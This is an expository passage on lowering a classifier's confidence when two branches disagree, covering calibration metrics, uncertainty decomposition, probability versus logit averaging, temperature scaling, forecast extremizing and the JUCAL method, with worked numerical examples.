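# Lowering a model's confidence when two of its branches disagree: methods, calibration evidence and cost

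## Confidence, calibration and disagreement between two predictions

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Neural network classifiers also output a probability for each class, and users often treat the highest one as a measure of how much to trust the answer. This can mislead them, because a network can give a wrong answer a probability close to 1. One remedy, called moderation, is to lower the probability when two predictions for the same input disagree. The predictions come from two branches, which may be separate networks, two output layers ("heads") on a shared trunk, or two altered copies of one model.

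Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, illustrate the idea with a history question. They asked Llama-3-8B when the United States entered the Second World War, and it answered "1942" with high confidence. The right year is 1941. They then ran the question and that answer through a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, which gave "1942" a low probability. This signalled a possible error without anyone having to supply the right answer. The check can fail, because two models trained on similar text may share a mistake and so agree on a wrong answer.

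Labelled data can also be used to correct a single model's confidence, which takes less compute than adding a second branch. Whether a second branch is worthwhile therefore depends on what disagreement adds after that correction.

### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here about 0.67.

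Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them (80%) are right, while the other 40 average 0.6 and 26 of them (65%) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

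Measured expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), using too few bins hides real errors and understates ECE, while using too many biases it upwards. A difference of a fraction of a percentage point between two methods therefore deserves little weight unless it persists with different bins.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were often badly overconfident. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling cut this to 1.26%. It divides all logits by one number, the temperature, which a developer fits on labelled data held out from training. A temperature of 2 turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, and confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so the answer never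 changes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that guarantees this. They also warn that if the model makes no mistakes on the held-out data, perhaps only because the sample is small, the fit pushes confidence towards 1.

The evidence on language models' calibration is mixed, so a developer has to measure calibration for the particular model in use. Mattei and Loureiro cite work in which models were fairly well calibrated after their initial training, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning removed some of that calibration. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* and found the opposite in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, where later training and a reasoning mode both lowered ECE.

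### The level of confidence and the order of confidence

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that its confidence is still useless for finding the mistakes. Calibration requires confidence to match accuracy, whereas finding mistakes requires wrong answers to receive less confidence than right ones. Conversely, a model that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high.

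AUROC for errors measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, and assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average. For example, suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.83.

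Across their 80 models, Tao and colleagues found little or no correlation between ECE, which measures the level of confidence, and AUROC, which measures its order. Recalibration mostly corrects the level. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of image encoders for medicine, reports that standard recalibration methods cut ECE by 54–77% but changed the encoders' AUROC by only about 0.001. With two classes, temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged because a single temperature raises or lowers all the confidences without changing their order. With more classes, the order can change somewhat.

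When a model's confidence ranks correct answers poorly against wrong ones, reducing errors means withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues put the typical AUROC of language models on factual questions at 0.70–0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets 25% of its answers wrong, and to bring that down to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. A second branch looks attractive because it might supply information that changes the ranking, which a single temperature can hardly do.

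Proper scoring rules measure level and order together. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) sets out the standard result that their expected value divides into a calibration part and a refinement part, which reflects how well the predictions separate the outcomes. Two such rules are in common use:

- The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. A prediction of 0.7 against 0.3 scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the favoured class is true and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it is not.
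- The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, which is 0.36 or 1.20 for the same prediction. Developers usually fit the temperature by minimising it.

Lower values are better for both the Brier score and NLL. If the favoured class is true 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an average Brier score of 0.42, and overstating it as 0.9 raises the average to 0.50. A scoring rule is proper if misstating the probability can't improve the expected score. NLL penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, because it grows without limit as the probability given to the true class approaches zero.

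All these measures depend on the data used to compute them. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Yet confidence separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because most digits received even higher confidence. Detecting out-of-distribution inputs differs from detecting errors, because a classifier trained on photographs may label a drawing of a cat correctly and an ordinary photograph incorrectly.

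### Measuring disagreement

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and one branch gives A a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5. Several scores can measure this disagreement.

The crudest measure of disagreement is whether the two branches give different answers. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call it simple and interpretable in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, but it ignores how far apart the predicted probabilities are. With a threshold of 0.5, branches at 0.51 and 0.49 count as a disagreement, while branches at 0.99 and 0.51 do not.

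*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses two graded scores. One is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the branches from their mean for each class, summed over the classes. The mean for A is 0.7 and each branch is 0.2 away from it, so A contributes 0.04. B contributes the same, so the variance is 0.08.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is calculated from entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. The divergence is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the branches, here 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15 bits. For two branches it cannot exceed 1 bit. The related Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a single class with near-zero probability in one branch can dominate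 it.

The score in Gorbett and Jana's example is based on the second branch's probability for the first one's answer, which is 0.5 if the first branch chose A. For an answer of several tokens (word fragments), they average the negative logarithms of the token probabilities and take the exponential. A one-token answer with probability 0.5 scores 2, and one with probability 0.01 scores 100. This suits language models because the second model only has to read the answer, not write its own. But the score reflects the second branch's doubt as well as disagreement. If both branches give the answer a probability of 0.5, they agree completely and the score is still 2.

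### Splitting the uncertainty of the average

Variance has a convenient property. Define the uncertainty of a prediction as

U(p) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

This is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. It is also the expected Brier score when the probabilities are correct, which is why 0.42 appeared above for a forecast of 0.7. Abe and colleagues show that

uncertainty of the average = disagreement + average uncertainty of the branches

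where disagreement is the variance. For two branches with probabilities p and q, this follows from the fact that ((p + q)/2)² equals (p² + q²)/2 − (p − q)²/4. Summing over the classes and subtracting from 1 gives the average uncertainty of the branches, plus a remainder that is exactly the variance.

In the example, the branch at 0.9 has U = 0.18 and the branch at 0.5 has U = 0.50, for an average of 0.34. The pooled prediction of 0.7 has U = 0.42. The disagreement is the pooled U minus the average U, or 0.08. If both branches gave 0.7, the pooled prediction would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

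| Probabilities for class A | Answer changed | Variance | Average U of branches | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | Second branch's probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | no | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | tie in second branch | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 and 0.45 | yes | 0.125 | 0.295 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

All three pairs average to 0.7, so anyone who sees only the pooled prediction, including a developer fitting a temperature to it, cannot tell them apart. Averaging has already lowered the more confident branch's prediction to 0.7. Lowering confidence further is justified only if answers in the lower rows are right less often than answers in the top row, which has to be tested by experiment.

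The same identity holds with entropy in place of U and the Jensen-Shannon divergence in place of variance. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) generalises this to proper scoring rules, each of which produces its own split. The Brier score gives the version in U, and NLL gives the version in entropy. In the second row, disagreement makes up 19% of the total under U and 17% under entropy.

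### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually read the branches' average uncertainty as aleatoric uncertainty (doubt due to noise in the data) and their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty (doubt due to what the model has not learned). *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares aleatoric uncertainty to a group of doctors who all feel too unsure to make a diagnosis, and epistemic uncertainty to a group who give contradictory diagnoses. On this reading, the pair at 0.7 and 0.7 has only aleatoric uncertainty, while the pair at 0.9 and 0.5 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.08.

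The distinction between aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) is a convention, and Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and its input features. Heiss and colleagues give the example of using price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month. Much of the outcome looks like noise until someone adds the location.

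The definitions of epistemic uncertainty can also conflict. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a case where only two models remain possible and each is certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if the term means disagreement, but close to zero under axioms that tie it to the number of models still possible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the disagreement term, in its entropy form, is not always the part that more training data removes. Its counterexample contains disagreement that no amount of ordinary data reduces but that one observation of a different kind eliminates.

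Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also be hard to estimate separately. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large benchmark in which estimates of the two had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set. It also relays the counterargument that valid estimates should correlate where noisy inputs tend to be the hard ones. That is reasonable, but a high correlation still means that disagreement adds less to ordinary confidence on such data.

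Having only two branches also limits what the disagreement score can show. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with N predictions, the two entropy terms cannot vary independently once the aleatoric term is below log(2)/N, which is half a bit for two branches. If one branch gives 1.0 and the other 0.9, their average entropy is 0.23 bits and their divergence is only 0.05 bits. In the version in U, the corresponding values are 0.09 and 0.005. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% in the largest networks, and adding ensemble members raised it. A low disagreement score from two confident branches is therefore partly a result of the arithmetic, and is weak evidence that either branch has learned the input well.

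## How averaging two branches lowers confidence, and when it goes too far

The simplest way to moderate a confident prediction is to average it with a second one. If one branch gives class A a probability of 0.999 and the other gives it 0.3, the average is about 0.65. The developer doesn't have to compute a disagreement score or choose a weight for it. But averaging lowers confidence whether or not the branches were overconfident, so averaging two well-calibrated branches can produce an underconfident prediction.

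### Averaging probabilities or logits

A developer can average either the branches' probabilities or their logits. If one branch gives class A a probability of 0.999 and the other gives it 0.3, averaging the probabilities gives 0.65, about 35 percentage points below the confident branch. With two classes, only the difference between the two logits matters, and it equals ln(p/(1 − p)) for a branch that gives A the probability p. The differences here are 6.91 and −0.85. Their mean is 3.03, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, less than 5 points below the confident branch.

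Averaging probabilities and averaging logits give different results because probabilities can't exceed 1, while logits have no limit. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the logit difference, so a very confident branch has much more influence on an average of logits.

| Branches' probabilities for class A | Average of probabilities | Average of logits |
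|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 and 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.999 and 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The first three pairs have the same mean probability, but averaging logits gives the most confidence to the pair that disagrees most. Moderation is supposed to produce the reverse order. The averaged confidence is still lower than that of the more confident branch.

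With more than two classes, averaging logits amounts to multiplying the branches' probabilities for each class, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a logical "and", and averaging probabilities to a logical "or". Suppose one branch gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50. Averaging probabilities leaves B at 0.49. Averaging logits raises B to 0.78, which is more than either branch gave any class, because each branch gives the other's top class a probability of only 0.01.

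Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that on every input, averaging probabilities and averaging logits both give a negative log-likelihood (NLL) no worse than the mean of the branches' NLLs. For the pair of branches that give A probabilities of 0.999 and 0.3, the mean NLL is 0.60 if A is true and 3.63 if B is true. Averaging probabilities lowers these to 0.43 and 1.05, and averaging logits lowers them to 0.05 and 3.08. On inputs with this pair of predictions, averaging logits is better only if A is true more than about 84% of the time. The proof compares each method only with the branches' mean NLL, so a good branch may still do better alone than averaged with a poor one.

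In experiments by Razafindralambo and colleagues with ensembles of ten networks, neither logit averaging nor probability averaging was consistently better. They varied a parameter that gives logit averaging at 0 and probability averaging at 1. NLL was lowest at 1.2–1.6 on CIFAR-100, 0.3–0.5 on a set of skin-lesion images, and 0.6–1 on film reviews. Two thirds of the skin lesions belong to one class, and the researchers cite *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data*, by Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham, for a similar advantage of logit averaging on unbalanced data.

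Whether averaging probabilities or averaging logits gives better calibration depends on whether the branches are too confident or not confident enough. Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, tested Monte Carlo dropout, which produces several predictions from one network by switching off random units. Its averaged probabilities were underconfident on CIFAR-10, and averaging logits instead cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 12.03% to 5.44%. But with a mixture of several such networks on handwritten digits, switching to logits raised the mean confidence in wrong answers on noisy images from 51% to 95%. They recommend averaging probabilities where safety depends on telling right answers from wrong ones.

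*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (Burenko and Vetrov, 2026) studied mixed ensembles, whose networks receive different parts of the input. On CREMA-D, a set of video clips with sound, some networks received the sound and others the pictures. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging uncalibrated probabilities gave the lowest, and calibrating each network before averaging probabilities gave accuracy in between.

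Their calibration results for pairs of networks were less consistent. In two tests built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, averaging logits gave an ECE of 2.4% and 3.1%, against 12.1% and 21.6% for averaging probabilities. On CREMA-D, each method had the lower ECE in three of six pairs. Averaging probabilities had its largest advantage in the pair whose video network had an ECE of 47% on its own, where it gave an ECE of 12.8%, against 26.0% for averaging logits. A plausible explanation is that this video network had poor accuracy and large logits, which would have dominated the average.

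Calibrating each branch before averaging can stop an overconfident one from deciding too many answers. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) describes pairs of one standard network and one trained for robustness. Calibrating each network first gave higher accuracy than other uses of the same validation data, such as tuning the networks' weights in the average, although accuracy on familiar data hardly differed. Despite these gains in accuracy, the confidence of the pooled prediction can still be wrong.

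### How much confidence averaging removes

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive the effect of averaging probabilities exactly for two classes. Let y be 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise, and let p be a branch's probability for A. Their deviation-from-calibration score is

DC(p) = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

where E means the average over inputs. The first term is the squared error, and the second is the squared error one would expect if p were correct. Overconfidence makes the actual error larger than expected and the score positive, while underconfidence makes it negative. A calibrated branch scores zero. A score of zero does not prove calibration, however, because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

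Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the expression in brackets simplifies to

y − p − 2yp + 2p²

Now replace p with the mean of two branches, m = (p + q)/2. The first three terms contain no square of p, so their value for m is simply the average of their values for the two branches. The last term behaves differently, because m² = (p² + q²)/2 − (p − q)²/4. Doubling this gives

DC(m) = ½ DC(p) + ½ DC(q) − ½ E[(p − q)²]

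Averaging lowers the Brier score by half the mean squared difference between the branches' probabilities. For branches at 0.9 and 0.5, the reduction is 0.08, which equals their variance. Half of the reduction comes from a smaller squared error and half from a larger p(1 − p), which means lower confidence. A pooled prediction can therefore have a better Brier score than its branches but worse calibration.

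Whether lowering confidence helps depends on how well calibrated the branches are before averaging. If both have a score of 0.08 and their mean squared difference is 0.16, the pooled score is zero. If both are calibrated, the pooled score is negative if they differ on any inputs. Calibrated branches can differ because calibration constrains groups of predictions, not individual ones. If both branches are underconfident, averaging makes the result more underconfident.

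The identity also implies that, for K equally weighted branches that differ from one another by the same amount on average, the reduction is (K − 1)/K times the mean squared difference. This factor is 0.5 for two branches and 0.97 for thirty, so a pair has about half the effect of a large ensemble, whether that effect is helpful or harmful.

### Experiments on averaging and temperature scaling

Rahaman and Thiery tested these predictions on small training sets, where networks tend to be badly calibrated. They trained 30 networks on each set from different random starts. They also used mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. Mixup often improves accuracy, but it lowers confidence and can leave a network underconfident. In all five cases below, averaging the networks' probabilities raised accuracy and made calibration worse.

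| Data and number of images | Accuracy, one network → average | ECE, one network | ECE, average | ECE, average with a fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 66.5% → 70.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 46.8% → 55.3% | 5.4% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Retina scans, 5,000 | 61.3% → 64.4% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), 1,000 | 78.7% → 80.9% | 14.5% | 18.2% | 3.5% |
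| Handwritten digits, 500 | 89.3% → 90.5% | 6.4% | 8.4% | 2.1% |

The Brier score improved in all five cases despite the higher ECE, as the identity allows. On CIFAR-10, averaging lowered the Brier score from 0.464 to 0.431, and fitting a temperature to the average lowered it further to 0.417. Rahaman and Thiery did not recalibrate the single networks in this comparison, so the last column overstates the benefit of averaging 30 networks.

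ECE on CIFAR-10 was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen. Averaging four networks produced 77% of the increase seen with fifteen, and averaging eight produced 93%. The factor (K − 1)/K predicts 80% and 94%, which is close, given that the identity is for two classes and a different measure.

Averaging can harm calibration even without mixup. In another experiment, Rahaman and Thiery trained networks without mixup on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. The single networks were overconfident, with an ECE of 9.8%, and averaging them reduced it to 5.9%. When they then fitted a temperature to each network, the single networks' ECE fell to 2.1%, but averaging raised it to 13.2%. The networks were the same in both cases, so the difference came from their calibration before averaging.

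As a remedy, they propose averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the pooled prediction. In this experiment, that gave an ECE of 3.4% and the lowest NLL of the three averages, 0.770, against 0.782 for plain averaging and 0.859 for averaging calibrated networks. Fitting one shared temperature before averaging, chosen so that the average comes out calibrated, worked about as well on the small training sets. It left each network just overconfident enough to offset the effect of averaging. The best temperature was below 1 in all their experiments, so the averages had to be made more confident.

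The pattern held on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, where ECE rose from 6.6% for single networks to 15.1% for the average and fell to 1.7% with a fitted temperature. Rahaman and Thiery also report that the temperature widened the gap in median entropy between CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar classes from 0.359 to 0.521. That result is weaker evidence, because a temperature can widen the gap between two groups without improving the ranking of individual inputs.

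Fitting a temperature after pooling still requires labelled data. On the small sets, Rahaman and Thiery often used only 50 labelled images, and the ECE of 4.9% on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across different choices of those 50. Fitting the temperature on the training images instead did not improve calibration.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument that works for any number of classes. No branch gives the pooled answer a higher probability than it gives its own top answer, so the pooled confidence cannot exceed the branches' average confidence. If the branches are calibrated overall, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. So if averaging makes the answers more accurate, the pooled prediction must be underconfident by at least the gain in accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 experiment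 with calibrated networks, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 78.4%, which implies that the pooled confidence was at least about 7.6 points too low.

Wu and Gales trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-100 and averaged ten of each. Calibrated networks again produced underconfident averages, and the best temperature for the average was consistently lower than for its members. But when they chose the temperatures to minimise ECE, it mattered little whether they did so before or after averaging. Fitting them before averaging gave an ECE of 3.2% for LeNet, a small early design, and 1.6–2.1% for the three larger designs. Fitting one temperature afterwards gave 2.2% for LeNet and 1.6–1.8% for the others. Except for LeNet, these differences are too small to be strong evidence for either order.

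These experiments used image classifiers that are small by current standards. The effect may differ in size in other models, but the arithmetic is the same, and later work supports the main finding. In one of Burenko and Vetrov's ImageNet tests from 2026, averaging the probabilities of two networks raised ECE from the better network's 8.3% to 21.6%. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also describes the relationship between members' calibration and the ensemble's as non-trivial. It applies a shared temperature before averaging, which lets developers check the individual members but, unlike a temperature fitted after averaging, can change the final answer.

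### When agreement should raise confidence

Forecasters knew of this problem before researchers studied it in neural networks. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if more than one of them has weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the event's overall frequency.

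The average of two calibrated branches can be underconfident. Suppose classes A and B are equally likely, and two branches each pick the right class 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each assigns its pick a probability of 0.80, so each is calibrated. Both are right on 64% of inputs (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%. When they agree, they are right 0.64/0.68 = 94% of the time, but the average of their probabilities is still 0.80.

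When these branches disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so averaging 0.8 and 0.2 correctly gives 0.5. All of the underconfidence comes from inputs where the branches agree, and it adds up to an ECE of about 10%. Fitting a temperature after pooling can remove it completely. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logit difference, which turns 0.80 into 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Adding the branches' logits instead of averaging them gives the same result.

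Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the average through an S-shaped curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. Setting the curve's two parameters to 1 leaves the average unchanged. Setting both to 3 turns 0.80 into 0.94 and again leaves 0.5 unchanged. The forecaster fits the parameters to past outcomes, much as a developer fits a temperature. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites later studies in which versions of this method beat plain averaging on calibration and sharpness.

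*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives another reason why averaging can lower confidence too far, one that does not require independent information. Random errors near the ends of the probability scale tend to pull an average towards 0.5. Suppose the evidence warrants a logit difference of 3, or a probability of 0.95, but two branches give logit differences of 1 and 5. Their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.99, which average 0.86, while averaging the logits recovers 0.95.

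The argument for a further increase in confidence depends on the branches having different information. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, show that shared information weakens this argument and can reverse it. In one example, two analysts forecast whether a borrower will default after each has seen two earlier borrowers. They start with every default rate equally likely, so an analyst who has seen d defaults among n borrowers forecasts (d + 1)/(n + 2). If the first analyst saw two defaults and the second saw one, they forecast 0.75 and 0.50, which average 0.625.

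If the analysts saw four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted, and the right forecast is 4/6 = 0.67. If one borrower was in both samples, that borrower must have defaulted, because the first analyst saw only defaults. The analysts then saw two defaults among three borrowers, and the right forecast is 3/5 = 0.60. The average is therefore too close to 0.5 when the samples are separate and too far from it when they overlap.

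The same applies to the branches that are right 80% of the time. Suppose the second branch gives the same answer as the first on a random share of inputs because of what they have in common, and answers independently on the rest. This share equals the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | How often the branches agree | Confidence warranted when they agree | Temperature needed after averaging |
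|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For k equally good forecasters whose information has the same pairwise correlation ρ, Lichtendahl and colleagues derive a weight of 1/((k − 1)ρ + 1) on each transformed forecast. With two forecasters, the weight falls from 1 when ρ = 0, which adds up their evidence, to ½ when ρ = 1, which averages it.

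Two networks that differ only in their random starts are usually far from independent. They learn from the same examples, including any mislabelled ones, and Lichtendahl and colleagues note that models often pick up similar features from a shared training set. They also receive the same input when in use, so if a photograph is too blurred to tell a wolf from a dog, the second network has no extra detail to work with. In Burenko and Vetrov's ImageNet tests, the networks were closer to independent because each received a different photograph of the same class. This may explain why averaging probabilities did so badly there and averaging logits, which usually gives more confidence, did so well.

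A developer rarely knows the correlation in advance, so they have to fit the temperature on labelled data. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, an essay on combining forecasts, objects that pushing an average towards 0 or 1 adds a parameter that someone must choose. Fitting that parameter on held-out data makes the choice less arbitrary, but a single temperature still doesn't account for how far apart the branches were. JUCAL, a method from Heiss and colleagues, addresses this by fitting a separate setting for disagreement.

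## Setting how strongly a disagreement counts

A developer can give the disagreement between two branches its own weight and use labelled data to set that weight. Averaging the branches gives no control over how much their disagreement counts, even if the developer fits a temperature afterwards.

### Moderated outputs and weather forecasts

The physicist David MacKay proposed a "moderated output" for neural networks in his 1992 paper *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*. Training leaves some doubt about a network's weights, so MacKay treated the logit for each input as uncertain too, with a mean *a* and a variance *s*². With two classes, the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference between the logits into a probability. Averaging the sigmoid over a bell-shaped distribution of logits has no simple formula, so MacKay used an approximation:

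moderated probability = σ(a / √(1 + πs²/8))

If *a* is 2.2 and the variance is zero, the probability is 0.90. A variance of 4 lowers it to 0.80, and a variance of 16 lowers it to 0.69. The formula shrinks the logit difference but never reverses its sign, so the answer stays the same.

MacKay estimated the variance from a single network by measuring how sharply the training loss rises as the weights change. Two branches provide a cruder estimate. If they give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their logit differences are 2.20 and 0, with a mean of 1.10 and a variance of 1.21. MacKay's formula then gives a probability of 0.71, almost the same as the 0.70 from averaging the probabilities. Neither calculation has a weight the developer can adjust, so if the branches differ too little or too much, both calculations lower the confidence too little or too much.

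Weather forecasters faced the same problem and fitted a weight. They run a weather model several times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the runs as a guide to how uncertain the forecast is, but the runs often differ too little. In 2005 Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues proposed a forecast in the form of a normal distribution, with

variance = a + b × (variance of the runs)

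The constants *a* and *b* were fitted to recent forecasts and the weather that followed. The constant *a* keeps the forecast from becoming certain when all the runs agree, and *b* sets how much their spread counts. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, two runs that both predict 12 degrees give the forecast a standard deviation of 1 degree, while runs at 10 and 14 degrees give 3 degrees. If past errors were no larger on days when the runs differed more, *b* is close to zero and the spread has almost no effect on the forecast.

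### JUCAL's two constants

JUCAL, the method from Heiss and colleagues, applies a fitted weight to classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Divide every branch's logits by a constant c₁, as in temperature scaling.
2. Find the mean of the branches' logits, and multiply each branch's distance from that mean by a second constant, c₂.
3. Turn each branch's adjusted logits into probabilities and average them.
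4. Choose the c₁ and c₂ that give the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out labelled data.

For two branches and two classes, let *m* be the mean of the branches' logit differences and *d* half the distance between them. The pooled probability is

½ σ((m + c₂d)/c₁) + ½ σ((m − c₂d)/c₁)

Branches at 0.9 and 0.5 have *m* = *d* = 1.10. In all three cases below, c₁ = 1. With c₂ = 0, both terms equal σ(1.10) and the result is 0.75, the same as averaging the logits. With c₂ = 1, the branches keep their original probabilities and the result is 0.70. With c₂ = 2, their logit differences become 3.30 and −1.10, which correspond to probabilities of 0.96 and 0.25, and the result is 0.61.

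| Branches' probabilities for class A | c₂ = 0 | c₂ = 1 | c₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 and 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Moderation requires confidence to fall as disagreement grows, which happens only when c₂ is above 1. The constant has no effect on the top row because the distance between branches that agree is zero.

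Adjusting both constants can raise confidence on some inputs and lower it on others. With c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 2, confidence for the agreeing pair rises from 0.70 to 0.84, while confidence for the pair at 0.9 and 0.5 falls to 0.55.

With two branches and two classes, changing c₁ or c₂ cannot change the answer, because the average of the two sigmoids exceeds 0.5 exactly when *m* is positive. Raising c₂ therefore only moves the confidence towards 0.5. With more branches or classes, the answer can change, so JUCAL can also affect accuracy.

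The labelled data determine whether disagreement should get extra weight. Suppose c₁ is 1 and the held-out data contain many inputs where one branch gives A a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. If A is true for 61% of them, the best c₂ is about 2. If A is true for 75%, the best c₂ is 0, and disagreement lowers the confidence no further than averaging the logits already does. Heiss and colleagues don't allow c₂ to be negative.

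JUCAL includes two simpler methods as special cases. Setting c₂ = 0 averages the logits and applies a temperature, and setting c₂ = 1 applies a shared temperature to each branch before averaging the probabilities. JUCAL doesn't include fitting a temperature after averaging the probabilities, so only experiments can show whether it does better than that method.

JUCAL cannot detect a mistake that both branches make with similar confidence. If both give a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, *d* is zero and c₂ has no effect, while a c₁ of 0.5 raises the confidence to 0.99. When shared mistakes are common in the held-out data, fitting produces a larger c₁, which lowers confidence on every input where the branches agree, including those where they are right.

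### JUCAL's results

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on predictions that another research group had saved from fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters. The six tasks included sorting news articles by subject and judging whether film reviews were favourable. Each task had one version with the full training data and one with a tenth of it. The researchers built ensembles of five and fifty networks by repeatedly adding whichever network most reduced NLL on the validation data, with repeats allowed.

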